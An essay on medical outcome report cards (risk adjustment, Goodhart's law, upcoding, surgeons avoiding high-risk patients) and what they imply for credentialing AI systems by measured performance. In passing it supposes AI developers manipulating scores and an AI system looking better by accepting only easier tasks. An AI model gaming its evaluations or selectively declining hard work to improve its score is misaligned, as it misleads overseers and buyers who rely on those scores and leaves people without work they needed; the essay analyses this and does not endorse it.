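# What outcome reporting in medicine shows about credentialing AI systems

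## Published death rates and the argument for credentials based on results

Outcome reporting in medicine means following patients after treatment, counting how many died or suffered other harm, and publishing the counts for named hospitals or clinicians. The published tables are called report cards. The US federal government began publishing death rates for hospitals nationwide in 1986, and New York State began naming individual heart surgeons in 1991. Much of the evidence comes from bypass surgery (coronary artery bypass grafting, or CABG), an open-heart operation that routes blood around blocked heart arteries. It is common, risky enough for deaths to show up in the statistics, and was the first operation to have report cards on individual surgeons.

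A credential is formal permission or a certificate to do a defined kind of work. Doctors mostly earn theirs through training and examinations. A performance-based credential depends on measured results instead, and US organ transplantation has moved furthest toward this approach. Companies and governments now certify AI systems partly on measured performance too, so they can draw on medicine's three decades of experience with scoring and with how people react to being scored.

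### From Codman's cards to the state registries

Ernest Amory Codman, a surgeon at the Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, made the case for outcome reporting in the 1910s. In *A Study in Hospital Efficiency*, Codman (1918) complained that hospital trustees had their accounts audited but did not check whether patients got well. Under his "end result system", every patient had a card listing the symptoms, the diagnosis used to choose the treatment, the treatment, any complications, the final diagnosis, and the result each year afterward. When a result fell short, the reviewer attributed it to a lack of skill, judgment, care or equipment, or diagnostic ability, to the patient's disease or refusal of treatment, or to a calamity that surgeons did not know how to prevent. Codman applied the system to his own work. In the book's first case, he operated on a man with painful indigestion for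 a duodenal ulcer, found none, and printed the code for a diagnostic error in the margin.

Codman also wanted trustees to credit staff for successful treatment and promote them accordingly, which is close to a performance-based credential. His colleagues were reluctant. According to *The End Results of Health Care*, a later account of his work, the profession largely excluded his private hospital from its referrals, and the hospital was on average no more than half full.

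National figures came some seventy years later, in March 1986, when the Health Care Financing Administration, which then ran the federal Medicare insurance program, released its first analysis of death rates among hospitalized Medicare patients. A revised version in December 1987 covered 5,971 hospitals. According to *An Assessment of HCFA's 1988 Hospital Mortality Analyses* (1988), by the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, the agency gave each hospital's number of patients, the percentage who died, and the range of death rates expected for its mix of patients. About 4 percent of hospitals fell outside their range. The agency warned readers not to treat the difference between actual and expected death rates as a direct measure of quality. It had used administrative records and sorted all diagnoses into 17 broad groups. Even after it redrew the groups in 1988, the death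 rates of single diagnoses within "severe acute heart disease" ranged from 9.9 to 79.2 percent, so a hospital that treated many patients with the deadliest of these diagnoses could look bad regardless of its care.

Hospitals objected to Medicare's published death rates, and the releases stopped after 1993. In *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1*, Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues (2017) trace the Society of Thoracic Surgeons' national database to this dispute. The society wanted comparisons built on clinical records. Medicare resumed publishing death rates in June 2007, for heart attack and heart failure.

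New York had reached the same view about data. Its health commissioner, David Axelrod, was worried about high unadjusted death rates after bypass surgery at some of the state's hospitals. In 1989 the state set up the Cardiac Surgery Reporting System, a clinical registry to which heart surgery departments report each patient's condition before the operation. The state published hospital results in 1990 and surgeon results in 1991, when it also added a registry for angioplasty, the opening of a blocked heart artery through a catheter. Pennsylvania's Health Care Cost Containment Council started its guide to bypass surgery at about the same time. New Jersey followed in 1997 with data from 1994 and 1995, and Massachusetts and California followed in 2003. Five states have reported bypass results for both hospitals and surgeons, according to *Cardiac Surgery in New Jersey*, the New Jersey Department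 of Health's technical report on operations in 2022 and 2023.

In Britain the push came from a scandal over children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where concerns about excess deaths had gone unanswered for years. A public inquiry examined the surgery done there between 1984 and 1995. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) lists the release of results for individual consultants among the inquiry's key recommendations. The surgeons' society published a report in 2003 that named every consultant heart surgeon in the country but withheld their death rates, stating only whether each one met the society's standard. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* (Waterworth, Soon and colleagues, 2008) gives that standard as a result within the 99.99 percent confidence limits of the national average,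 which only a very extreme record would miss.

The *Guardian* then used the new Freedom of Information Act to demand surgeons' figures from every hospital, in whatever format they had. It printed crude death rates beside rates adjusted by several methods, and Waterworth and colleagues thought the comparisons were meaningless. Official publication came later, with the regulator's results for surgical units in 2007 and mandatory reporting across ten specialties in 2013 (Exworthy, Gabe and colleagues, 2019, *Professional autonomy and surveillance*).

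### How a score is made

Adjusting crude death rates for case mix, meaning how sick a hospital's patients were to begin with, can reverse the ranking of two hospitals. This statistical correction is called risk adjustment, and it aims to separate a hospital's performance from its case mix. The state programs all do it in much the same way.

Analysts start with a risk model, usually a logistic regression fitted to every bypass patient in the state:

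log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is a patient's probability of dying, each x is a factor the hospital recorded before surgery, such as age or kidney failure, and each b is a weight estimated from the state's own patients. New Jersey's current model is based on 7,524 operations and 128 deaths. Kidney failure that requires dialysis raises the odds of death almost twelvefold in this model, and cardiogenic shock, in which the heart fails to pump enough blood, raises them about fifteenfold. A death counts if it happens during the hospital stay or within 30 days of the operation.

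The analysts then add up the probabilities of all the patients a hospital operated on. The sum is its expected deaths, E. Dividing the actual deaths, O, by that sum gives the observed-to-expected ratio, and a last multiplication turns the ratio back into a percentage:

risk-adjusted rate = (O / E) × statewide death rate

An invented hospital did 150 bypass operations in a year and lost 4 patients. Of its patients, 90 had a predicted risk of 1 percent, 50 had 3 percent, and 10 had 21 percent. Expected deaths are 0.9 + 1.5 + 2.1 = 4.5, and the ten sickest patients account for nearly half of that. The ratio of actual to expected deaths is 4 / 4.5, or 0.89. If the statewide rate is 2.2 percent, the hospital's risk-adjusted rate is 0.89 × 2.2, or 1.96 percent. Its crude rate of 2.67 percent is worse than the state's, but its adjusted rate is better because a provider with average performance would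 have lost slightly more of these patients.

The reversal also occurs in real data. *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (New York State Department of Health, 2018) lists 4 deaths in 149 operations at Westchester Medical Center in 2015, a crude rate of 2.68 percent, and 2 deaths in 113 at Bellevue Hospital, or 1.77 percent. But Westchester's patients were much sicker, with an expected death rate of 2.15 percent against Bellevue's 0.95. After risk adjustment, Westchester has the lower rate, 1.94 percent against Bellevue's 2.89.

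Neither figure means much without its margin of error. New Jersey publishes the formula for its 95 percent confidence limits, which gives the invented hospital a range of about 0.5 to 5.0 percent. One more death would have moved its adjusted rate from 1.96 to 2.44 percent, from below the state average to above it. These programs count a provider as an outlier when its whole interval lies above or below the statewide rate, meaning that chance doesn't plausibly explain the difference. By New Jersey's formula, the invented hospital would need ten deaths, more than twice the expected number, to count as a high outlier, and no deaths to count as a low one.

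Real report cards identify very few hospitals as outliers. New York's table for 2015 lists 38 hospitals, of which one was a high outlier, with 6 deaths in 36 operations, and none was a low outlier. New Jersey could calculate rates for 16 hospitals in 2022 and 2023 and found one outlier, which had a low death rate. Hospitals in these states may now be very similar, or a year or two of operations may include too few deaths to tell them apart. The tables alone can't show which explanation is right, and the question matters more as more depends on the score.

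### What a bad score costs

The same adjusted death rate can go privately to the surgeon, appear in a newspaper, or go to an official who can close the program. These uses differ in the consequences of a bad result.

Private feedback mainly causes surgeons discomfort and extra work, and patients and competitors need not hear of it. The Veterans Administration, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, copied Medicare's method in 1988 but meant the results primarily for its own quality staff, as the General Accounting Office noted in *A Comparison of VA and HCFA Methods for Analyzing Patient Outcomes* (1988). New York gives some private feedback alongside its published results. Members of its advisory committee of heart specialists have visited particular hospitals and told some of them to bring in outside consultants. Private feedback is not clearly less effective than publication. In *Public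 reporting of cardiac surgery performance*, Shahian, Edwards and colleagues (2011) concluded from earlier studies that confidential feedback also improves care.

Public reporting puts reputations at stake, but contrary to theory, few patients went elsewhere, and the same review found no substantial effect on referrals or market share. Institutions react more than patients do. When the federal government published hospital death rates for 1986 and 1987, the head of the Medicare agency directed the outside groups that monitored care under Medicare to scrutinize every hospital with high mortality, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Report Points Out Hospital Death Rates*. Dranove (2003) points out that private insurers and large employers use published death rates to decide which doctors and hospitals to include in their networks.

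A surgeon who falls below the threshold for a credential must stop operating, and a program that does so must close. The harm from a poor published score varies with the score, but a credential is either held or not, and a difference of one death would have moved the hypothetical hospital above to the other side of average. Credentialing and public reporting sometimes overlap. A hospital that an insurer drops from its network has in effect lost a credential for that insurer's patients. The British list of 2003 was pass-or-fail, like a credential, but carried no formal penalty. New York's registry data serve both regulatory and public purposes, according to the University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative*.

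### The argument in four premises

Why go as far as a credential? The case for it comes down to four premises.

1. Results are what matters. Training, equipment and procedure are worth having only because they lead to good results.
2. It is possible to compare results fairly between providers whose cases differ in difficulty.
3. Measured results predict results in use, meaning the results that the next patients will get.
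4. Attaching consequences to the measure does not break that link.

If all four conditions hold, an official who grants permission based on results will pick out good providers better than one who looks at diplomas. The same argument applies to AI systems, with the system in place of the surgeon, tasks in place of operations, and task difficulty in place of case mix, and it depends on the same four conditions.

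The first premise, that results should be checked, is Codman's. He accused trustees of relying on what their staff "is said to be able to do" without ever checking what it did. Few people would reject this premise, but they may disagree about which results to check. Report cards for heart surgery mostly count deaths, because deaths are easy to define and hard to dispute. A patient may care nearly as much about having a stroke, or about being able to climb stairs a year later. Credentialing an AI system based on the share of tasks it completes raises the same worry if its rare failures are the serious ones.

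Risk adjustment is meant to make the second premise true, and how well it does so depends on what the model leaves out. The federal releases failed largely because their risk adjustment was inadequate. New York tried to fix this by using more detailed clinical data.

A surgeon's score has a large advantage on the third premise because it comes from real patients, treated in the ordinary course of work. The operations it measures differ from later ones mainly in when they took place. New York published its figures for 2013 to 2015 in February 2018 and warned that hospitals might have changed in important ways since. Someone choosing a hospital that spring was relying on operations at least two years old. An AI system usually gets its score on a test that somebody assembled, before it starts the work it is meant for. Time passes between the test and the job, but the test also differs from the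 job itself, so the premise assumes more for AI systems than it does for surgeons.

### Goodhart's law

The general doubt about the fourth premise is known as Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. Keith Hoskin reworded it in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern made it popular in 1997, according to Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

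The slogan is too strong, since many measures remain useful as targets. Majka and El-Mhamdi work out when they do. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is everything else that moves the score. For a surgeon, G would be the quality of care, and ξ would include luck, illness that the risk model missed, and how the hospital filled in its forms. They model pressure on the measure as keeping only the cases where M exceeds a threshold m, and raising m.

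Suppose G and ξ both follow bell curves, and G varies more. The average of G among the survivors then keeps climbing as the threshold rises, roughly as

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

where a is the variance of G, b the variance of ξ, and c their covariance. If quality varies twice as much as the error and the two are unrelated, about two-thirds of an extreme score is real. Meanwhile the correlation between score and quality among the survivors sinks toward zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. The providers at the top are good ones, though their order at the top says almost nothing.

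The outcome is much worse when the error ξ has a heavy tail, so that enormous errors occasionally occur but enormous quality does not. In one constructed example, large errors also tend to accompany low quality. As the threshold rises in that example, the average of G falls to its minimum, so the providers with the highest scores are the worst ones.

So whether the fourth premise holds depends on the size and shape of the gap between score and goal. The model also favors the premise by assuming that nobody tries to cheat, when in practice surgeons, hospitals and AI developers can manipulate ξ directly. An observed-to-expected ratio falls when fewer patients die, but it also falls when the hospital records its patients as sicker than they are. Raising a score without raising the quality it is meant to show is called metric gaming.

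Codman saw a version of the problem in 1913, decades before Goodhart. Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues quote him asking whether surgeons who think too much about mortality will fail to do "desperate operations which we should do." His example was removing the stomach to treat cancer, which he thought justified even if half the patients died from the operation, since they would almost certainly die without it. He doubted that any surgeon in private practice had a strong enough reputation to survive such a record. He still wanted the results published, because he believed that privacy encouraged hospitals to deceive and that publicity discouraged it.

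## Whether publishing results made care better

New York ran the first large test of Codman's idea, and the early results looked excellent. Edward Hannan and Mark Chassin, who helped build the state's heart surgery registry, reported with colleagues in 1994 that risk-adjusted mortality after bypass surgery had fallen 41 percent from 1989 to 1992, the program's first four years. Their data covered 57,187 operations at 30 hospitals. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, found that adjusted death rates kept falling across the state through the 1990s, and that weaker hospitals closed part of the gap with stronger ones in the early years.

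### Death rates after publication in other places

*Has the publication of cardiac surgery outcome data been associated with changes* (Bridgewater, Grayson and colleagues, 2007) covers 25,730 first-time bypass patients of 30 surgeons from April 1997 to March 2005. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 2.4 to 1.8 percent, while the expected death rate rose from 3.0 to 3.5 percent. The ratio of observed to expected deaths therefore fell from 0.80 to 0.51.

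That ratio fell because the observed death rate fell and the expected rate rose. If the expected rate had stayed at 3.0 percent, the ratio would have ended at 0.60, so roughly two-thirds of the improvement came from fewer deaths and one-third from patients being recorded as sicker. Some of them clearly were sicker, or at least older, since the median age rose from 63 to 65 and age is hard to falsify. The number of high-risk patients also rose, from 449 a year to 547, which makes it less likely that surgeons improved their figures by refusing difficult cases. Upcoding, or recording patients as sicker than they are, is harder to rule out because each hospital checked its own data and nobody outside did.

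California's figures don't have this problem. The state began reporting in 2003, and by 2006 observed mortality had fallen from 2.9 to 2.22 percent while expected mortality stayed at about 3.05 percent, according to the 2017 review by Shahian and colleagues.

The longest comparison comes from Massachusetts. In *Mandatory public reporting of cardiac surgery outcomes* (2019), Shahian, Torchiana and colleagues compared 39,400 bypass operations in the state with 1.8 million in the rest of the country. All the operations took place from 2003 to 2014 and were recorded in the same national database, using the same definitions. After risk adjustment, Massachusetts patients had 21 percent lower odds of dying within 30 days (99 percent confidence interval, about 4 to 34 percent). The state's observed death rate was about the same as the national rate in 2003 and lower afterward, which is roughly what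 we would expect if reporting helped.

But the state had no reliable data from before its program, so the study can't show the earlier trend. Massachusetts also limits how many hospitals may offer heart surgery, so it has fewer, busier programs, mostly in teaching hospitals or their affiliates. Busy hospitals and teaching hospitals tend to have better results with or without report cards. The state's death rate was lower than the nation's more or less from the start, and after adjustment it did not improve significantly faster over the twelve years.

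### What would have happened anyway

New York's 41 percent is a before-and-after figure. To get from there to the effect of publication, one has to subtract the improvement that New York would have made without it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers use a similar state without report cards as a substitute:

effect of reporting ≈ (change in New York) − (change in the comparison state)

In *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (1997), William Ghali and colleagues used Massachusetts, which published no results at the time, as a comparison state. They calculated its risk-adjusted mortality trend from operations in 1990, 1992 and 1994 and compared it with the trends that New York and northern New England had reported. According to Cutler and colleagues' summary, mortality in New York did not fall significantly more than in Massachusetts between 1990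 and 1992.

This seriously weakens the claim that report cards caused New York's decline, though it doesn't quite refute the claim. A real difference could be too small for two states' data to detect. Massachusetts surgeons could also read about New York's results and worry that their state would be next. And the comparison starts in 1990, so it leaves out any gains New York made in the registry's first year.

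However, that first year is a weak baseline. The 2019 Massachusetts study left out the program's first year because of coding problems, and it notes that the early New York reports had similar problems. Hospitals new to a registry may fail to record some of their patients' illnesses, which makes expected deaths too low and the adjusted death rate too high. As the recording improves, the adjusted rate falls even if care stays the same.

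Shahian, Normand and colleagues (2001) point out in *Cardiac surgery report cards* that heart surgery mortality also fell nationwide, including in states that did not monitor quality at all. Some researchers have argued that mortality fell more steeply in New York than nationally, while others have argued that states without any routine reporting did about as well.

Even a perfect comparison state would not show whether publication itself improved care, because report card programs do several things at once. Within about two years, New York began collecting clinical data, showed hospitals how they compared with others, sent experts to some of them and published the results. In northwest England, hospitals had been giving surgeons structured feedback since 1997, four years before any hospital's death rate was published. Individual surgeons' figures were not published until 2005, when the study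 period ended. Bridgewater and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of publication from the effect of collecting and using the data.

The closest test of sharing outcome data without publishing it comes from Northern New England, where hospitals shared results confidentially and sent teams to watch each other work. The 2001 review rates this approach as highly effective. An August 2026 review by Leivaditis and colleagues credits public reporting with "modest improvements in selected clinical outcomes", which is about as much as the studies above support.

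A report card could save lives if patients moved to better surgeons, bad surgeons stopped operating, or surgeons and hospitals got better at their work. Each of these changes would show up differently in the data, so we can learn more by looking for them separately than by studying overall death rates further.

### Whether patients choose better surgeons

Patients could have gained a lot by using the tables. In *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (2006), Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein examined what would have happened to patients who used the latest available report to pick a provider. Those who picked a top performer had about half the chance of dying of those who picked one from the bottom quarter. Adjusted mortality was 1.58 percent for the best tenth of surgeons and 3.20 percent for the worst tenth, according to MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report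 Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share*. The scores were some years old when they came out, but they still predicted how later patients would fare, at least at the extremes, which supports the premise that measured results predict results in use.

Few patients used the published results to choose a hospital. Jha and Epstein found no link between a provider's score and its later market share. "There's no real evidence that patients use the information to pick a better hospital," Jha said in the Commonwealth Fund's *Patients May Be Making Fatal Mistake Ignoring Bypass Ratings* (2006). One of the two hospitals that Massachusetts named as high-mortality outliers increased its share of the state's bypass operations the following year, from 4.4 to 4.7 percent.

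Most bypass patients reach a surgeon through a cardiologist, but cardiologists mostly did not use the tables on their patients' behalf. In a New York survey from the 1990s, 62 percent of the cardiologists who replied said the reports had no effect on their referrals, and 78 percent did not routinely discuss them with patients. Researchers repeated the survey in 2011, after twenty years of publication. By then 94 percent knew of the reports, but 71 percent had never discussed them with a patient, and only 25 percent said the reports had a moderate or substantial effect on where they sent patients. In a Pennsylvania survey, 87 percent of cardiologists said the reports had little or no influence on their referrals. Many of them distrusted the tables, and 79 percent of the doctors in that survey thought the risk adjustment was inadequate. Shahian and colleagues collect all three surveys in their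 2017 review.

Some evidence suggests that publication did affect which surgeons patients got. In *Quality Report Cards, Selection of Cardiac Surgeons, and Racial Disparities*, Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues (2004) studied 13,078 Medicare patients who had bypass surgery in New York in 1991 and 1992, just before and after the first surgeon-level report. They split each surgeon's adjusted death rate into a part people could already have guessed, for example from the surgeon's hospital and years of experience, and a remainder that the report newly revealed. Before publication, the remainder had no relation to which surgeon a patient got. Afterward, a surgeon's odds of being chosen fell 6 percent for each extra percentage point in the remainder.

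The same study suggests why such shifts may do little for patients as a group. The effect was clear among patients from well-educated neighborhoods and absent among those from the least educated ones, who became more likely to end up with high-mortality surgeons. A good surgeon can do only so many operations, so when informed patients fill the schedule, others have to go elsewhere, and total deaths may hardly change. Mukamel and colleagues thought this might be temporary, since good surgeons could expand and weak ones could improve.

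Hospitals publicly flagged for high mortality lost some patients. Cutler and colleagues compared each New York hospital with itself before and after its first flag, using monthly data from 1991 to 1999. Flagged hospitals did about 4.9 fewer bypass operations a month over the next year, a drop of roughly 10 percent for an average hospital. The loss was all among lower-risk patients, who have more time to choose a hospital, and it was no longer statistically significant after the first year. Hospitals flagged for low mortality had no detectable gain in patients. These findings fit with Jha and Epstein's result if patients and doctors react to a public warning but ignore ordinary differences in rank.

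### Whether weak surgeons leave

Surgeons paid much more attention to the tables than patients did. In Jha and Epstein's data, 20 percent of the surgeons in the bottom quarter stopped doing bypass surgery in New York after a report came out, compared with 5 percent of the rest. They stopped within two years, according to California Healthline's *Report Cards Might Improve Health Care Quality*.

It is less clear that the report cards drove them out. The surgeons who left had a median age of 61, and some would have retired soon anyway. Of the 18 who answered questions about their decision, 10 said the report card had not influenced it. Jha and Epstein traced 25 of the 31 who left and found that 9 had retired, 7 had nonclinical jobs and 9 were still doing bypass surgery in other states. New York's average looked better after those 9 left, but any risk they posed moved with them to patients in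 other states.

A rough calculation also shows that departures can't explain much of the decline. Suppose that the bottom quarter of surgeons treats a quarter of the patients, and that all of those surgeons have the 3.20 percent mortality of the worst tenth. A fifth of them leave, and all their patients go to surgeons from the best tenth, at 1.58 percent. The statewide death rate then falls by

0.25 × 0.20 × (3.20 − 1.58) ≈ 0.08 percentage points

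The state's average mortality in the 1990s was about 2.5 percent, so even on these generous assumptions one round of departures lowers that rate by about 3 percent. Several rounds would lower it further, but nowhere near 41 percent in four years. Hannan, Kumar and colleagues also found, in *The Decline in Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery Mortality in New York State*, that adjusted mortality fell among surgeons at every level of experience studied, from few operations a year to many, a pattern that departures at the bottom would not produce.

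Epstein also worried about the departures because the tables might label the wrong surgeons as poor performers. He said that labeling the right ones is acceptable, but labeling the wrong ones is "extraordinarily disruptive". Most surgeons have so few patient deaths in a year or two that some of the labels will be wrong.

### Whether hospitals and surgeons improve

The New York hospitals that lost patients after being flagged for high mortality also improved. Cutler and colleagues found that their adjusted mortality, which had averaged 3.82 percent before the flag, fell by 1.2 percentage points in the following year and stayed down for about three years. Mortality changed little at hospitals flagged for low mortality.

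Their figures imply that this improvement prevented more deaths than patients going elsewhere did. An average hospital did about 50 bypass operations a month, so a flagged one lost around 59 patients over the year. If all of them went to hospitals with average mortality, their moving prevented less than one death. Among the 540 or so who stayed, a fall of 1.2 percentage points in mortality prevented six or seven deaths.

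Some of those six or seven probably don't reflect better care. A hospital is usually flagged because of both poor care and bad luck, and bad luck tends not to last. A flagged hospital that changed nothing would therefore be likely to look better the next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and the study's before-and-after design doesn't remove it. It is hard to say how much of the fall it explains.

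In October 2005 Massachusetts named a hospital as a high-mortality outlier, based on operations from 2003, and temporarily closed its heart surgery program. A state-appointed panel of experts recommended extensive changes, and the hospital replaced staff and leaders and reorganized the program. Its results improved. The state labeled it an outlier again in October 2007, but for operations from 2005, most of which came before the closure. By then its share of the state's bypass patients, which had dropped from 6.5 to 4.9 percent, had risen to 7.1 percent. Most of the pressure on the hospital came from the state, which could have closed the program without publishing anything.

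Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, used Pennsylvania's report cards to test two reasons surgeons might improve when their results are published. Surgeons who care only about income should respond to a score only as far as it changes demand, while surgeons who also want to be good at the job should respond to learning that colleagues do better, even if no patients leave. Kolstad separated the two motives by looking at information that was new to the surgeons but had no bearing on demand. Surgeons' response to this information was about four times as large as their response to profit.

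This is the best available explanation of how report cards could improve care even though patients ignore them, but it doesn't establish how much care improved. Because demand barely moved, the financial incentive was weak, and a response four times as large as the one it produced may still be modest. The evidence also comes from one state and one profession, whose members train for a long time and have a strong sense of rank.

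### Who needs to see a score

Of the three explanations, improvement by surgeons and hospitals has the best support, mainly because the other two effects are too small to account for much. Scores therefore help most when they reach the people who can change how the work is done, namely surgeons, hospital managers and officials who can demand changes. They help considerably less when they reach patients.

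Northern New England's results suggest that scores don't have to be public to improve care. But publication may be what gets the data collected. Bridgewater and colleagues think it probably helped British heart units get money for the staff and computers needed to collect results, and most of medicine, which faced no such pressure, had not routinely collected them. Confidential feedback also leaves the public unable to tell whether a hospital has acted on a bad result, which was the problem at Bristol.

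With AI systems the balance could be different. A developer usually tests a model before anyone else does, so it may learn little from a published score, and the response that Kolstad measured depended on new information. To prompt that response, an outside evaluator would have to look for failures that the developer had missed. Buyers might use scores more than heart patients do, because a company choosing software isn't making the choice while ill, doesn't need to stay close to home, and can try two products before committing to one.

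## Avoidance of high-risk patients

Surgeons can lower their death rates by getting better at surgery or by choosing healthier patients. The most serious objection to report cards is still that they tempt surgeons to choose healthier patients, a temptation Codman recognized in 1913.

Risk avoidance means declining a patient who might benefit from treatment because a bad result would hurt the provider's score. Surgeons can also have good reasons to refuse a patient. Some patients will almost certainly die with or without an operation, and refusing them spares them a futile one. A surgeon may also leave a difficult case to a more capable colleague, which researchers call matching. Shahian and colleagues point out that publishing outcomes could encourage these two kinds of refusal too, which would benefit patients.

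The surgeon's published death rate improves in all of these cases. Whether a refusal harmed the patient depends on what happened afterward, and surgical report cards omit patients who never had an operation.

### What the death rate of treated patients leaves out

Suppose two hospitals each receive 100 heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock. The patients are equally ill and the doctors equally skilled at both hospitals. Hospital A performs angioplasty on 80 of its patients. Hospital B performs it on only the 40 who are least ill.

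| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 80 | 40 |
| Deaths among treated patients | 32 | 10 |
| Published death rate | 40% | 25% |
| Patients not treated | 20 | 60 |
| Deaths among untreated patients | 14 | 42 |
| Deaths among all 100 patients | 46 | 52 |

Anyone who chose by the published rates would pick hospital B, even though six more patients die there. At both hospitals, 10 of the 40 least ill patients and 14 of the 20 sickest die. Hospital A treats the 40 in between and 22 die, while hospital B leaves them untreated and 28 die. Treating them saves six lives but adds 22 deaths to hospital A's published record.

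Risk adjustment fixes only part of this. A perfect risk model would predict 32 deaths among A's treated patients and 10 among B's, so both hospitals would have an observed-to-expected ratio of exactly 1. B would lose its false lead, but the two hospitals would now look equally good, and the six extra deaths would still not show. They happen among patients who are in neither the observed nor the expected count. No improvement to the model can help, because the analysts only have data on treated patients. (An AI system graded only on the tasks it accepts could look better than it is for the same reason.)

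Counting deaths among everyone with the condition reveals the problem and distinguishes risk avoidance from harmless refusals. If treatment had been futile for the 40 patients in between, 22 of them would have died at hospital B as well, and each hospital would have lost 46 patients. If B had sent those 40 patients to A in time, they would have had the same results as A's patients.

Doctors may avoid hard cases even when risk adjustment gives them credit for taking them. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons. First, doctors can see things that no database records, so they can turn down patients who are sicker than their data suggest. Second, weak surgeons may do almost as well as strong ones with healthy patients but much worse with sick ones, so treating only healthy patients makes them hard to distinguish from the best. Third, the outcome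 of a hard case is uncertain even when the model estimates its risk correctly, so doctors who dislike risk may avoid it.

Suppose the invented bypass hospital with an adjusted rate of 1.96 percent accepts one more patient, who has a 40 percent risk of death. If the patient lives, the adjusted rate falls to 1.80 percent. If the patient dies, it rises to 2.24 percent, just above the state average. On average, accepting the patient barely changes the hospital's rate, but a surgeon who fears a bad rating more than they value a good one will refuse.

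### The dispute over bypass surgery

The first well-known evidence of avoidance came from Ohio. Omoigui and colleagues (1996) suspected that New York's death rate had fallen partly because high-risk patients were leaving the state for surgery, and examined 9,442 bypass operations at the Cleveland Clinic from 1989 to 1993. The 482 patients from New York were unusually ill. Forty-four percent had already had open-heart surgery, compared with 21.5 percent of the patients from Ohio, and 5.2 percent died, compared with 2.9 percent. The two groups had shown no such gap in deaths from 1980 to 1988. More patients were also coming from New York, about 96 a year, up from 61 in the earlier period. Omoigui and colleagues concluded only that publishing outcomes "may have been associated with" more high-risk referrals.

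New York's officials disagreed, and Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono (1996) defended the program in *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics*. Shahian and colleagues summarize three objections to the Cleveland study. New York released its first report card in December 1990, so the study's "after" period began about two years too early. The study's 482 patients were 0.65 percent of the 74,359 New Yorkers who had bypass surgery in those years. New York's surgeons also seemed to be taking more high-risk patients. Operations on patients with a predicted risk above 7.5 percent rose 73 percent, from 804 in 1990 to 1,391 in 1992, while low-risk operations rose 11.4 percent.

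The officials are clearly right about the size of the effect. Cleveland received about 35 extra New Yorkers a year, and at 5.2 percent mortality about two of them would have died. New York's surgeons were doing nearly 15,000 bypass operations a year, and several hundred patients died annually, so departures to Cleveland can't explain a 41 percent decline in mortality.

The 73 percent figure is less convincing because it counts patients whom hospitals recorded as high-risk, and some of the rise may come from better recording in the registry's early years. Shahian and colleagues also argue that surgeons had little commercial reason to avoid hard cases, since they lost few patients after a bad score. But if Kolstad is right, surgeons could have avoided these cases just to keep from looking worse than their colleagues. Transfer data also leave out patients who were too ill to travel or never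 found a surgeon.

Eric Peterson and colleagues used national Medicare records to measure how often elderly patients left New York for bypass surgery in any other state. From 1987 to 1989, between 12.5 and 14.3 percent of elderly New Yorkers who had the surgery went out of state for it. By 1992, the share had fallen to 11.3 percent. Over the same years, the share of New York's elderly bypass patients who were over 80 rose from 7 to 11 percent, and the share with a recent heart attack rose from 8 to 12 percent. Elderly heart attack patients in the state also became significantly more likely to have the operation, according to California Healthline's *Cardiac Care*.

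This is good evidence against widespread avoidance of sick patients, but weaker evidence against limited avoidance, because surgeons across the country were taking on older and sicker patients in these years. New York's rates rose about as fast as the nation's but stayed lower, and avoidance could have slowed the rise without reversing it.

Patients in cardiogenic shock and emergency patients were rarer in Massachusetts's bypass data than in the national data, according to Newswise's *Mandatory public reporting of coronary artery bypass grafting associated with better patient outcomes*. This was partly because the state had other doctors review which patients were classified this way, and they changed some of the classifications. The state's patients still had a higher expected death rate than the nation's, which suggests that surgeons were not turning away large numbers of sick patients.

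### Dranove and colleagues' test

The most damaging result for bypass report cards comes from Dranove and colleagues, who used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to follow two groups of elderly patients across the country, those who had bypass surgery and those admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Surgeons choose whom to operate on but have no control over who has a heart attack. So if report cards led surgeons to avoid sicker patients, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania should have become healthier relative to those in other states, and heart attack patients should not.

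Their regression for hospitals was, in simplified form:

ln(severity) = state + year + p × report card + controls + error

The variable "report card" equals 1 for New York from 1991 and for Pennsylvania from 1993, and 0 otherwise. The state and year terms control for lasting differences between states and trends that all states share, so p measures the change in severity that came with report cards. In Dranove and colleagues' 2002 working paper of the same title, the severity of bypass patients fell by 2.4 to 5.3 percent, depending on the specification, while heart attack patients did not become healthier.

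The average severity of patients' illness can fall even if no one refuses a sick patient, and that is roughly what happened with bypass surgery. Heart attack patients became more likely to have a bypass within a year, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points on a base of 13.1 percent. The whole increase was among people who had not been in a hospital the year before. The sicker patients' chance of having a bypass hardly changed, but they became less likely to have an angioplasty, by 1.5 to 1.7 points, and less likely to have a diagnostic catheter examination on the first day.

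The sicker patients also had significantly and substantially more bad outcomes afterward, while the healthier ones gained no measurable benefit from their extra operations. Across all heart attack patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about half a percentage point. Deaths within a year rose by 0.45 percentage points from a base of 33 percent, though this evidence was statistically marginal. Hospital spending also rose. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had made patients and society worse off, at least in the short run.

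Critics have mostly objected to the study's measure of severity, which was spending on the patient's hospital care in the previous year. Shahian and colleagues call this approach idiosyncratic. It is also crude, because about 71 percent of the heart attack patients had no hospital spending in the year before, so the measure can't distinguish between them. It also rates a patient who was hospitalized for a broken hip the year before as sicker than one who has a massive first heart attack and no prior hospital spending.

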